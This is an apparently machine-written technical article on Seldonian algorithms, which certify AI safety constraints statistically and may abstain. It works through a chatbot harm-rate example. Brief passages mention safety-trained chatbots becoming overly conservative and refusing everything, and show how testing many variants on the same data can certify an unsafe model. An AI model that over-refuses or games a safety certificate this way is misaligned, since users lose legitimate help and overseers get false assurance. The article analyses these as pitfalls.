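# Statistical certification of AI safety constraints when the system may abstain

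## Certificates, failure probabilities and the option to return nothing

A machine-learning algorithm takes in data and produces a model, such as a formula that predicts students' grades, a rule for dosing insulin, or a chatbot. Most of these algorithms return whichever model scored best, even when there is too little data or the sample is unlucky. A smaller family of algorithms can also return nothing. The user sets a safety constraint and a tolerated probability of error in advance, and the algorithm returns a model only if held-out data, which were not used to choose the model, support the claim that it meets the constraint. Otherwise the algorithm abstains and outputs "No Solution Found" (NSF). A returned model carries a statistical certificate, but it is easy to misread what the probability in that certificate refers to.

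Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues set out the general framework for these algorithms in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019). They named them Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who turns to probabilities in a world where fixed laws of robotics have failed. They objected that ordinary machine learning leaves the hard part of ruling out a harmful behavior to the user. The user must either remove the harmful models from the search, which requires knowing which ones they are, or add a penalty for the behavior to the score the algorithm maximizes, which requires knowing how large the penalty should be.

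In an earlier preprint on the same framework, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) showed how hard it is to choose the penalty's weight. They simulated job applicants from two groups and wanted the gap in average prediction error between the groups to stay below 0.1. A weight of about 4.9 achieved this on average. Halving the weight left the gap well above 0.1, and doubling it made the predictions needlessly inaccurate. An ordinary user could not have found this weight, because finding it took far more data than the user would have. But a user can choose the limit of 0.1 without analyzing any data, and a Seldonian algorithm takes that kind of limit as input.

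### The terms of the guarantee

The guarantee has four ingredients. The data, D, are everything the algorithm receives: the whole training set, not one example in it. The algorithm, a, is a function from data to a model, so a(D) is the model that comes out when D goes in. The constraint function, g, attaches a number to every model, zero or less if the model meets the constraint and positive if it violates it. Delta (δ) is the largest probability of failure that the user will accept. An algorithm is Seldonian if

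Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The only random thing in this expression is D. If the engineers had collected their data a week later they would have had a different sample, the algorithm would have produced a different model, and g would have taken a different value. (Many algorithms also use random numbers of their own. Thomas and colleagues simply count those as part of D.)

Suppose a company training a chatbot will accept harmful answers to at most 1% of prompts. Let h(θ) be the share of prompts, over the whole distribution, that a model θ answers harmfully, so that g(θ) = h(θ) − 0.01. A model that answers 0.4% of prompts harmfully has g = −0.006 and is safe under this constraint, while a model at 1.3% has g = +0.003 and is unsafe. The company sets δ = 0.05. It must be able to recognize a harmful answer, but it doesn't need to know h(θ) for any model because the algorithm works from data.

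Other constraints take the same form. In the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams, and g was the absolute gap between the average prediction errors for men and for women, minus 0.05. A user may also impose several constraints, each with its own δ, but each guarantee covers only its own constraint. If the company adds a second constraint on leaks of private data, also with δ = 0.05, the probability of violating at least one could be as high as 0.10. To keep that probability to at most 0.05, the company can combine the two constraints into a single g that equals 0 when a model meets both and 1 when it does not.

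### Two probabilities that look alike

In the chatbot example, the 1% limits the share of prompts on which a particular model does harm. The 5% limits how often the algorithm, run on a fresh data set each time, returns a model whose harm rate exceeds 1%. The 2017 preprint by Thomas and colleagues makes this distinction. A given model's harm rate is a property of that model and doesn't depend on what data were collected, while the rate of returning bad models is a property of the algorithm.

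If a thousand companies each drew their own sample from the same source of prompts and ran the same algorithm, the guarantee means that no more than about 50 of them should end up with a model whose harm rate is above 1%. The rest would have a model within that limit, or no model. A model within the limit can still do harm. With a harm rate of 0.8%, it would give about 8,000 harmful answers to a million prompts. δ also doesn't limit how bad the failures are. Harm rates of 1.1% and 30% each count as one failure, so a company that cares about the difference has to add a second, looser constraint with a much smaller δ.

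Part of the trouble is notation, since the 1% is built into the definition of g, leaving δ as the only visible probability. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on the automatic design of control policies, uses a separate symbol for each probability. Its guarantee is that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of meeting a situation in which the policy breaks a safety constraint or falls short of its promised reward is at most ε. In those terms, the chatbot company demands ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. This guarantee has the same form as the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory, in which "probably" refers to the draw of the data and "approximately" to the quality of the result. Thomas and colleagues make the same comparison and remark that people are commonly confused about which terms are random.

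Some methods merge the two levels into one average. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, let the user declare a tolerance α for the expected loss, where the expectation runs over the calibration data as well as over the next case. This is a different promise, and neither promise implies the other:

| Hypothetical algorithm | Average harm rate | Probability of a model above 1% |
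|---|---|---|
| Returns a harmless model for 90% of data sets, and one with a 10% harm rate for the other 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Returns a model with a 1% harm rate for 95% of data sets, and one that is always harmful for the other 5% | 5.95% | 5% |

The algorithm in the top row meets an average limit of 1% but fails the Seldonian guarantee at δ = 0.05, and the one in the bottom row does the reverse. The better choice depends on whether the user is more concerned about the average over many draws of the data or about a bad result from a single draw.

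### Why "this model is 95% safe" is not on offer

A company cannot conclude from the guarantee that its particular model is safe with probability 95%, though that is what it would most like to hear. In frequentist statistics, a probability is a long-run frequency over repeated draws, and once the model is fixed there is nothing left to draw. Its harm rate is a single number, perhaps 0.7% or 1.3%, so the probability that it is safe is either 0 or 1. That probability isn't useful, because nobody knows which of the two it is.

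Before arriving at their formulation in 2017, Thomas and colleagues considered requiring the algorithm to choose a model θ with Pr(θ ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ, where S is the set of safe models. Any given model is either in S or not, so this probability is 0 or 1, and the requirement reduces to choosing a model from S, which the user does not know. They then considered replacing the probability with a degree of belief computed from the data. But an algorithm free to pick any model that the data make look safe at level δ may well pick one that looks safe by luck. Its probability of returning an unsafe model can be as large as δ times the number of models in the search, capped at 1. With δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 at twenty models. They therefore put the constraint on the algorithm as a whole, which also lets a designer prove that it holds before anyone has collected data.

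People have long misread confidence intervals in the same way. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the mistake to confusing what we know before seeing the data (the procedure will capture the true value in 95% of samples) with what we know afterwards about the single interval we computed. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that a 1999 study by Ferrill and colleagues presented as correct the statement that a confidence interval gives the range where the true mean "is likely to reside".

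Calculating a probability for one particular model requires an extra assumption. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, for intervals, that this assumption is a prior distribution, which states how plausible the various values were before the data came in. A company willing to commit to a prior over the harm rates of its chatbots could calculate the probability that this chatbot's rate is below 1%. Seldonian algorithms don't use a prior, so they don't provide that probability. Instead, δ bounds the probability that the algorithm returns a model and the model is unsafe, which differs from the probability that a model is unsafe given that the algorithm returned it.

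### Upper confidence bounds

Nobody can observe h(θ), so the certificate has to rely on an estimate with a margin. An upper confidence bound on g(θ) is a number U, calculated from a sample by a procedure that gives U ≥ g(θ) in at least a fraction 1 − δ of samples. U varies from sample to sample for the same model. If U ≤ 0, the data support the claim that the model meets the constraint, and a standard Seldonian algorithm returns the model.

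UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, calculates the bound with Student's t-statistic:

U = (sample mean) + (sample standard deviation / √m) × t,

where m is the number of observations and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. Suppose the company tests its chatbot on 2,000 fresh prompts and finds 10 harmful answers, a rate of 0.5%. The margin works out at 0.26 percentage points, so the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.76% and the bound on g is −0.0024. The model passes. With 400 prompts and 2 harmful answers the observed rate is again 0.5%, but the margin grows to 0.58 points, the bound on the harm rate rises to 1.08%, and the model does not pass. It may be the very same model. The smaller sample just doesn't support the claim.

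The t-formula assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples but only a rough approximation when harmful answers are this rare. An exact binomial calculation gives bounds of about 0.85% and 1.6%. The verdicts stay the same here, but the margin is smaller.

### Where the option to return nothing came from

The option to return nothing comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from the rewards that follow its actions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) aimed to make such learning usable where a bad policy would be costly or dangerous. One of its test cases was ad targeting, with real data from a Fortune 20 company. The user picks δ and a minimum level of performance, such as that of the current policy. The algorithm then outputs either a new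 policy or No Solution Found, and the probability that it outputs a policy below the minimum is at most δ. In the notation above, g is the minimum minus the policy's true performance. The data come from the past, so the guarantee is only approximate if the future does not resemble it. The paper states this caveat, which also applies to all later work. For the chatbot, the 1% therefore refers to prompts like those in the data.

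In the 2015 work, "unsafe" could only mean "performs worse than the minimum". The 2017 preprint let the user define unsafe behavior with any function g from a broad class, and kept the option to return No Solution Found (NSF). Thomas and colleagues argued that there will sometimes be too little data for any algorithm to certify any model, and that forcing an answer would then break the guarantee. By convention, therefore, NSF counts as meeting every constraint. The *Science* paper followed in November 2019 with algorithms for regression, classification and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definitions to the training of language models.

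A Seldonian algorithm abstains by returning no chatbot at all, which is easy to confuse with a chatbot's refusal to answer a prompt. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison is already a finished model producing one of its outputs, and so is a medical classifier that passes a difficult scan to a radiologist. Refusals affect the certificate only through g. Chittepu and colleagues note that models trained to put safety first may become overly conservative and refuse to respond. In the extreme case, a chatbot that refuses every prompt has a harm rate of 0 and g = −0.01, so an algorithm could return it with a valid certificate even though it is useless. An algorithm may also abstain rather than return a chatbot that never refuses and whose true harm rate is well under 1%, because 400 prompts were too few to show that the rate was below the limit.

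## Why returning nothing counts as meeting every constraint

When 400 prompts are too few to certify a chatbot, the algorithm outputs NSF. NSF answers no prompts, so it has no harm rate, and the value of the constraint function g for NSF has to be assigned. The guarantee requires this value because it covers every data set the algorithm might receive, including those that lead it to abstain. Chittepu and colleagues set g(NSF) = 0. In the supplement to the *Science* paper, Thomas and colleagues add NSF to the set of possible outputs and require only that g(NSF) ≤ 0 for every constraint. Either definition works because the guarantee depends only on whether g is above zero.

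Under this convention, an algorithm fails only if it returns a model that violates the constraint. δ therefore bounds the joint failure probability, which is the probability that the algorithm returns a model and that model is unsafe. Abstaining can still cause harm in practice, depending on what the company uses instead.

### When the algorithm has to return a model

An algorithm that cannot return NSF must return a model even when every model is unsafe. In the simulation of job applicants in the 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues gave one group an average aptitude of 1 and the other an average of −1. Suppose a user wants the average prediction and the average prediction error each to differ by less than 0.1 between the groups. The gap in predictions and the gap in errors always differ by 2, the true gap in aptitude, so every model violates at least one of the constraints. If an algorithm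 must return a model, there is therefore at least one constraint that it violates with probability at least 0.5. Thomas and colleagues point out that a Seldonian algorithm should return NSF with high probability here.

A forced choice can also break the guarantee when a safe model exists. Suppose the company must choose between chatbots A and B and doesn't know which of two populations its users come from. In the first population, A answers 0.5% of prompts harmfully and B answers 1.5% harmfully. In the second, the rates are reversed. The company has 20 prompts with both chatbots' answers. If A and B never fail on the same prompt, 2% of prompts get a harmful answer from one of them, so the chance that none of the 20 prompts gets a harmful answer is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67.

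A clean data set looks the same whichever population it came from. Given a clean data set, the algorithm picks A with some probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Its failure probability is then at least 0.67 × p in the second population, where A is unsafe, and at least 0.67 × (1 − p) in the first, where B is unsafe. These two bounds add up to 0.67, so one is at least 0.33, far above a δ of 0.05.

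More data would settle this case, but no fixed amount is enough for every case. If the two harm rates were 0.9999% and 1.0001%, even a million prompts would barely distinguish the populations, and the failure probability in one of them would still be at least 0.49. The excess in a harm rate of 1.0001% is too small to matter in practice, but it still counts as a violation. A Seldonian algorithm has to keep its guarantee without knowing the distribution of the data.

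The argument doesn't apply when some model is safe under every distribution, because an algorithm can return that model every time and never fail. The chatbot that refuses every prompt is one such model. But many constraints have no model like this. In the Brazilian grades problem, even a formula that predicts the same grade for everyone breaks the limit of 0.05 if the real averages for men and women differ by more than that.

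NSF ensures that there is always a safe output. An algorithm that always returns NSF satisfies g(a(D)) ≤ 0 with probability 1, for any δ, any distribution and any set of constraints, even contradictory ones. This proves that Seldonian algorithms exist, though Thomas and colleagues call this one "trivially Seldonian".

### The proof for an algorithm that does return models

Chittepu and colleagues prove the guarantee for a more useful algorithm in their Theorem 4.2. The algorithm uses the first part of its data to choose a single model, the candidate θ_c, and the held-out second part to calculate the upper bound U on g(θ_c). In the safety test, it returns θ_c if U ≤ 0 and NSF otherwise. With the notation slightly simplified, the proof is a chain of three relations:

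Pr(g(a(D)) > 0)

= Pr(g(θ_c) > 0 and U ≤ 0)

≤ Pr(g(θ_c) > U)

≤ δ.

The equality depends on the convention that g(NSF) = 0. In a failure, g(a(D)) is above zero, so the output can't be NSF and must be the candidate. The candidate is therefore unsafe, and it must have passed the test (U ≤ 0), since the algorithm returned it.

The next relation holds because if g(θ_c) is above zero and U is not, then g(θ_c) is greater than U. An unsafe candidate can therefore pass only if the upper bound U is below the value it was supposed to bound. A valid bound does this for at most a fraction δ of samples, which gives the last relation.

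A chatbot with a true harm rate of 1.3%, tested on 2,000 prompts with the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05, passes only if it gives 12 or fewer harmful answers. The expected number is 26, and the chatbot passes about 0.2% of the time. A chatbot with a harm rate slightly above the 1% limit passes just under 4% of the time. The chance of wrongly passing a model therefore comes close to the permitted 5% only if the model is barely unsafe.

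In the rest of the proof, Chittepu and colleagues argue that U is a valid bound because Student's t applies when the test observations are independent and each is an unbiased estimate of g(θ_c). Each observation is a harmfulness score for one response, and g is the average score minus a tolerance τ. But the printed algorithm computes the bound from the scores without subtracting τ, so the estimates are unbiased only if τ = 0. If τ = −4, a model with an average score of −2 has g = +2 and is unsafe, but it could easily pass the printed test. Subtracting τ from each score fixes this.

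The theorem also relies on the normal approximation behind Student's t. In the 2019 supplement, Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. They object to calling such an algorithm Seldonian on the condition that users apply it only where the normality assumption holds. By that standard, the algorithm in Theorem 4.2 is quasi-Seldonian. But the chain of three relations doesn't depend on Student's t and works with any valid upper bound.

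### Why the choice of candidate does not matter

The proof contains nothing about how the algorithm chose the candidate. To see why it doesn't need to, suppose that the company has used the first part of its data, D_c, to train a candidate and has not yet looked at the second part. The candidate is now one fixed model, and for any fixed model a valid bound comes out too low with probability at most δ. This is true whichever candidate D_c happened to produce, so it is also true on average over all possible D_c:

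Pr(g(θ_c) > U) = E[Pr(g(θ_c) > U | D_c)] ≤ δ.

The guarantee holds whether the candidate comes from an excellent training method, a careless one, or a competitor who wants the company to release something harmful. Thomas and colleagues likewise attribute the guarantee to the safety test alone. But the competitor must not see the test data. Otherwise, he could supply a chatbot that behaves well on those 2,000 prompts and badly on everything else. The bound would no longer be valid for that chatbot, because the choice of candidate would depend on the test data.

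Good training can still lower the risk. Only an unsafe candidate can lead to a failure, and each unsafe candidate passes with probability at most δ, so

joint failure probability ≤ δ × Pr(the candidate is unsafe).

If training produces an unsafe candidate for 20% of data sets and δ = 0.05, the probability of producing an unsafe candidate and returning it is at most 1%. The bound is 5% in the worst case, where every candidate is unsafe.

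### Two errors in print

In section 5.6 of the 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues gave the opposite convention, writing that one need only define g so that g(NSF) > 0 for every constraint. Read literally, this makes every abstention a violation. An algorithm with δ = 0.05 could then abstain on at most 5% of data sets, however little data it had. Returning NSF would not help an algorithm without enough data, because NSF would itself be an unsafe output. The equality in the proof would also fail, because g(a(D)) > 0 could now mean that the algorithm had abstained.

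The sign is almost certainly a misprint. In the same section, the authors conclude that adding NSF guarantees that Seldonian algorithms exist, and that the algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian. Both conclusions require g(NSF) ≤ 0, which Thomas and colleagues printed in the 2019 supplement.

The other error is in the last paragraph of the 2025 proof. Chittepu and colleagues note that their algorithm returns θ_c only when U ≤ 0, and infer that Pr(g(θ_c) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. This doesn't follow, because the inequality describes the candidate before the test. Suppose that training always produces the chatbot with a harm rate of 1.3%. The candidate is then always unsafe, so Pr(g(θ_c) ≤ 0) = 0. With 2,000 test prompts, it passes on about 0.2% of data sets, and the algorithm abstains on the rest. The probability of returning an unsafe model is therefore about 0.2%, which is below δ = 0.05, so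 the guarantee holds even though the printed inequality is false.

The theorem still holds, because the chain of three relations proves it without the faulty sentence. But the error matters to anyone who relies on that sentence, because it turns a statement about what the algorithm returns into one about how well training works. Rejecting bad candidates with the safety test doesn't ensure that training will produce a good one.

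Other papers in this line include returning a model in the event whose probability they bound. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) guarantees that the probability of returning a policy worse than the user's initial one is at most δ. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues), which concerns learning from records of past decisions, likewise bounds the probability that its algorithm returns an unfair solution. Chittepu and colleagues also word their guarantee this way in their abstract.

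### The algorithm that always abstains

Because returning no solution counts as meeting every constraint, a company could certify its chatbots with a program that ignores the data and always prints "No Solution Found". Thomas and colleagues answer that the designer must find the algorithm a that maximizes an objective f(a) among those that satisfy the constraints, where f measures how useful the whole algorithm is. A well-designed f gives a low score to an algorithm that always abstains, so the designer has a reason to look for one that abstains less often.

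This works only if someone decides how to score an abstention. For regression, Thomas and colleagues use the negative of the mean squared error as the objective, which gives NSF no score because NSF makes no predictions. If a designer gave it a score of zero on the grounds that no predictions means no errors, that would be the highest possible score, and an algorithm that always abstains would be optimal. The chatbot company could instead use the average helpfulness of whatever the algorithm returns, counting an abstention as zero and any worthwhile chatbot as positive.

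The guarantee doesn't rule out an algorithm that always abstains, because it only limits the probability of returning a model that violates a constraint. If a Seldonian algorithm is changed to return No Solution Found (NSF) in place of some of its models, that probability falls or stays the same, so the new algorithm is Seldonian too. This holds even if NSF replaces every model. The guarantee doesn't even require an algorithm to use its data. With δ = 0.05, a program could meet it by rolling a twenty-sided die, returning an untested chatbot on a 20 and abstaining on every other roll, because it would return the chatbot only 5% of the time.

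Adding a minimum return rate to the guarantee would bring back the original difficulty. If every available model is unsafe, then every return is a failure, so an algorithm that had to return a model for half of all data sets would fail half the time. In that case, no return rate above δ is compatible with the guarantee. The return rate must therefore stay part of the objective, which a designer tries to improve without promising a particular value. Thomas and colleagues require a Seldonian algorithm to satisfy the constraints but only to attempt to do well on the objective f, because finding the best possible algorithm is generally intractable. In their classification experiments, they plotted the probability of returning a solution separately from the probability of violating a constraint.

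## How a candidate is chosen and tested

The Seldonian guarantee does not prescribe how an algorithm searches for a model or how it tests one. Many published versions nevertheless share the same design, and UMass warns against mistaking it for the only one. Suppose the chatbot company has 2,500 prompts, keeps its limit of 1% harmful answers and sets δ = 0.05. It would proceed as follows:

1. Split the prompts at random into 500 candidate prompts and 2,000 test prompts.
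2. Using only the candidate prompts, choose the most helpful chatbot that looks likely to pass the safety test. This is the candidate.
3. Have the candidate answer the 2,000 test prompts, rate the answers, and compute an upper confidence bound U on g.
4. Return the candidate if U ≤ 0. Otherwise return NSF.

Thomas and colleagues' 2017 regression algorithms used 20% of the data to choose a candidate and 80% to test it. Language models need far more data for training, and in one experiment with a training set of 72,000 samples, Chittepu and colleagues reserved 4,000 for the test. UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a companion tutorial, lists the best split as an open problem. With too little candidate data, the algorithm finds a poor candidate, and with too little test data, the margin in U is too wide for even a good candidate to pass.

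### Why the algorithm splits the data

An upper confidence bound is too low for at most a fraction δ of samples, provided that nobody used the sample to choose the model. The company could break this condition unintentionally by skipping the split, testing 1,000 variants of its chatbot on the same 2,000 prompts, and keeping whichever gives the fewest harmful answers. Suppose every variant has a true harm rate of 1.3%, so each has about a 0.2% chance of passing the exact binomial test. If the variants' failures are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one passes and the company certifies an unsafe chatbot.

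Training makes this worse because it adjusts the model to the same examples it will later answer. As Thomas and colleagues put it, the ratings used in the bound are no longer statistically independent once the model depends on all of them, and the formulas for the bound assume independence. With the split, the algorithm can compare as many variants as it needs on the candidate prompts and then test only one.

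*Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) also applies this idea, in optimization under uncertainty, by generating candidate solutions without using the validation data. The method can therefore bound how far a candidate's true rate of meeting the constraints falls below the observed rate, and it corrects the bound when comparing several candidates.

### Choosing a candidate that is likely to pass

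If the algorithm simply chose the most helpful chatbot, the candidate would often fail the test and the company would be left with nothing. The algorithm therefore predicts the result of the test from the candidate data. In the version that UMass teaches, a model qualifies as a candidate only if

(mean on the candidate data) + 2 × (standard deviation on the candidate data / √m) × t ≤ 0,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the estimates of g, m is the number of *test* prompts, and t is the same quantile of Student's distribution as in the safety test. Among the models that qualify, the algorithm picks the one with the best score on its main objective.

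Apart from the factor of 2, this is the safety test with the candidate data used in place of the test data. The factor is included because a model fitted to the candidate data tends to look safer on them than it is. Suppose a chatbot gives 3 harmful answers to the 500 candidate prompts, a rate of 0.6%. Without the factor, the predicted upper bound on its harm rate is 0.88%, and it qualifies. With the factor, the predicted bound is 1.17%, and the algorithm rules it out. A chatbot with 2 harmful answers still qualifies with the factor, because its predicted bound is 0.86%.

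UMass calls the doubling a "hack" and would like a more principled replacement. The 2017 algorithm based on Hoeffding's inequality instead widens the predicted margin by a factor of √2. Chittepu and colleagues estimate harmfulness from small batches of data during training, so they add a margin for the batch size, multiplied by 4, and a margin for the test set size, multiplied by 2. They chose these factors because this combination gave a good balance of safety and helpfulness in experiments.

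Thomas and colleagues gave every model predicted to fail a worse score than any model predicted to pass, and made that score worse the further the predicted bound lies above the limit. The search therefore always has a direction in which to improve, even if no model qualifies. If it ends without finding a qualifying model, it still sends the best one it found to the safety test, which will probably reject it.

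None of these choices can raise the failure probability above δ, since the guarantee comes from the test. They affect how often the algorithm abstains and how useful its models are.

### Three upper bounds

The safety test needs a formula for U. The three in common use all assume that the test prompts are independent draws from the distribution the constraint is about. A company that wrote 200 prompts and paraphrased each ten times would have 2,000 prompts, but perhaps not much more information than 200 independent prompts provide.

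x̄ is the average harm rating over m test prompts. If raters mark each answer as harmful (1) or harmless (0), x̄ is the observed harm rate. The formulas below bound the true harm rate, and subtracting the limit of 0.01 from each gives a bound on g.

**Hoeffding's inequality** gives

U = x̄ + b × √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)),

where b is the width of the range in which every rating must lie, so b = 1 for yes-or-no ratings. The bound holds for any distribution within that range and for any sample size. But the margin depends only on b, δ and m, so it stays the same however little the ratings vary. With 2,000 prompts it is 2.7 percentage points, and a chatbot could not be certified at a limit of 1% even if it gave no harmful answers at all. That would take 14,979 prompts.

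The range used in Hoeffding's inequality must be that of the quantity being averaged. In the 2017 regression algorithm, each observation is the prediction error for a person from one group minus the error for a person from the other. The pseudocode sets b to an upper bound on the range of a single prediction error. The difference between two errors can have twice that range, so the printed margin is half as large as it should be.

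**Student's t** gives the bound from the introduction, U = x̄ + (s/√m) × t, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings. The ratings don't have to be bounded, and the margin is smaller when they vary less, so for rare harms this bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's. But it assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, and when harms are rare, a good approximation to normality can require thousands of prompts.

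**The exact binomial bound**, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, applies when each rating is yes or no. Suppose the candidate gives k harmful answers to m prompts. For any harm rate p we can calculate the probability of seeing k or fewer. This probability falls as p rises, and U is the value of p at which it has fallen to δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(m, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ᵐ⁻ⁱ = δ.

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of m. If the true harm rate were above U, the probability of a result this good would be less than δ. The bound holds without approximation for any sample size, even when harm is very rare.

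At δ = 0.05, the three formulas give these upper bounds on the harm rate:

| Harmful answers | Hoeffding | Student's t | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 27.4% | 0% | 13.9% |
| 0 of 299 | 7.1% | 0% | 0.997% |
| 2 of 400 | 6.6% | 1.08% | 1.6% |
| 10 of 2,000 | 3.2% | 0.76% | 0.85% |

The zeros in the column for Student's t are a serious defect. If no answer is harmful, all the ratings are equal, so the standard deviation and the margin are both 0, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0% even after only two prompts. A chatbot with a true harm rate of 1.3% gives no harmful answers to 20 prompts 77% of the time, so a company that relied on this test would return it that often instead of at most 5% of the time.

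### Quasi-Seldonian algorithms

An algorithm that relies on Student's t is quasi-Seldonian. Thomas and colleagues require such an algorithm to return an unsafe model with probability less than or *approximately* equal to δ. They also mention bootstrap bounds, which estimate uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the sample.

They argue for allowing such algorithms on practical grounds. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution, including very unfavorable ones, and they found that algorithms built on it tend to need too much data to be usable. They also point out that scientists rely on the same approximations in high-risk medical research. They worry that users may not know which false assumptions an algorithm makes, and ask researchers to state these assumptions clearly.

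The accuracy of the t-test's approximation depends on the sample size. A chatbot with a harm rate just above 1% should pass at most 5% of the time, but it passes the t-test 82% of the time with 20 test prompts, 9% with 400, and 6.5% with 2,000. It passes the exact binomial test 0%, 1.8% and 3.8% of the time at the same sample sizes. It would be misleading to call the t-test "approximately" valid at δ = 0.05 with 20 prompts, but with 2,000 it is close enough for many purposes.

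When raters mark harm as yes or no, the company has little reason to accept the approximation, because the exact bound is only slightly wider and gives a true guarantee. The trade-off that Thomas and colleagues describe arises mainly for constraints on an average score, such as a mean prediction error or the average output of a model that rates harmfulness. A company could use a cutoff to turn such scores into yes-or-no ratings and then apply the exact bound, but the constraint would then limit the share of answers above the cutoff instead of the average score.

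### How many prompts a certificate takes

The exact bound becomes very simple when the candidate gives no harmful answers. The probability that a chatbot with harm rate p answers m prompts without harm is (1 − p)ᵐ, so U solves (1 − U)ᵐ = δ. To certify a limit L, the company needs (1 − L)ᵐ ≤ δ, or

m ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − L).

For L = 1% and δ = 0.05, this gives 298.07, so the company needs 299 prompts. Other limits and values of δ give:

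| Limit on the harm rate | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 |

For small limits, m is approximately ln(1/δ)/L, so it grows in proportion to 1/L but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 takes 2.3 times as many prompts, while making the limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many. The company could certify the 1% limit with δ at one in a million using 1,375 clean prompts. Certifying a harm rate of one in a million at δ = 0.05 would take about three million.

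Reducing δ therefore takes few additional test prompts, whereas a stricter limit takes many. A company that wants a more reassuring certificate may be tempted to advertise a tiny δ for this reason, but a tiny δ does not reduce the harm that a chatbot within the limit may do. Some harms would be unacceptable even once in a million answers, and no ordinary budget covers enough random prompts to show that they are rarer than that.

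With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin shrinks only with the square root of m, so lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% takes a hundred times as many clean prompts, about 1.5 million.

The numbers in the table are minimums, since they apply only if no answer is harmful. If the company wants to allow one harmful answer, it needs 473 prompts instead of 299 for a limit of 1% at δ = 0.05. It must choose between these plans before testing. Running 299 prompts, seeing one harmful answer and then adding another 174 would give the chatbot a second chance to pass, which the calculation does not account for. A larger test is often worthwhile because many safe chatbots would fail one that allows no harmful answers.

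### Several constraints

If the company adds its second constraint, on leaks of private data, the definition of a Seldonian algorithm alone allows a 10% chance of violating at least one of the two. An algorithm could return a harmful chatbot for 5% of data sets and one that leaks data for another 5%.

The four-step algorithm does better because it runs both tests on the same candidate and returns it only if it passes both. If the chosen candidate leaks too much, it passes the leak test with probability at most 0.05, and having to pass the harm test as well can only lower its probability of being returned. The same argument applies to the harm test if the candidate is too harmful, and either argument is enough if it violates both constraints. So the probability of returning a chatbot that violates *any* constraint is at most 0.05, with no correction for the number of tests.

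Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. If the constraints have different values of δ, the probability of returning a model that violates any of them is at most the largest δ. This holds for any number of constraints, even if the tests all use the same prompts. The tests need no correction for their number because a candidate must pass all of them, so adding a test can't make an unsafe candidate more likely to be returned. Researchers do need a correction when a single success is enough to claim a discovery, since every extra test is another chance to succeed by luck. Adding tests also makes a safe candidate less likely to pass them all.

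Under the same rule, a second, looser limit on the harm rate can be added with few prompts to protect against the worst failures. Certifying a limit of 30% with δ set at one in a million takes only 39 prompts without a harmful answer, so a chatbot that gives no harmful answer on 299 prompts has already passed that test.

The 2017 regression algorithm uses stricter tests than it needs. It requires the gap d between the average prediction errors of two groups to lie between −ε and ε, where ε is the largest gap that the user accepts. Thomas and colleagues treat this as two constraints, d ≤ ε and d ≥ −ε, and test each at δ/2 on the grounds that both must hold together with probability 1 − δ. But the algorithm returns a model only if it passes both tests, so two one-sided tests at δ would have been enough. Moreover, a model can violate at most one of the constraints, since its gap cannot be above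 ε and below −ε at once.

The guarantee still holds with the split, since the probability of returning a model with too large a gap is at most δ/2, which is stricter than the user asked for. But the split makes the margins wider than they need to be. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 11% wider, and making up for that takes 23% more test data. For Student's t and a large sample, the margin is 19% wider, and making up for that takes 42% more.

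Splitting δ is sometimes necessary when a single constraint combines several estimates. In *Seldonian Toolkit*, Hoag, Kostas and colleagues describe software that lets users build such constraints. One of their examples requires the shares of men and women who receive a positive prediction to differ by at most 15 percentage points. UMass describes a method for such constraints that computes a confidence interval for each share and finds the largest gap the intervals allow. If the interval is 57% to 63% for men and 49% to 55% for women, the largest gap is 63 − 49 = 14 points, so the model passes.

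Suppose the true rate for men exceeds the rate for women by more than 15 points. The model can pass wrongly if the upper end of the interval for men is too low, or if the lower end of the interval for women is too high. Either error may be enough, so each is allowed a probability of δ/2. The other two ends are used to test for a gap in the opposite direction. UMass requires both intervals to hold simultaneously, which leaves δ/4 for each of the four ends if δ is split equally. By the intersection–union argument, the tests for the two directions can each use the full δ, so every end can have δ/2.

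### Testing control policies in simulation

The candidate and test data need not come from one fixed collection. *SMC-ES* designs policies for simulated robots, and a simulator can supply new test cases at any time. Its algorithm starts with a small training set of scenarios, each with a starting position and a sequence of disturbances. It searches for a policy that meets every safety constraint in all of them and earns as much reward as possible in the worst one. It then runs the policy on new random scenarios. If the policy meets every constraint and earns at least its promised reward in all of them, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the failures to the training set and searches again.

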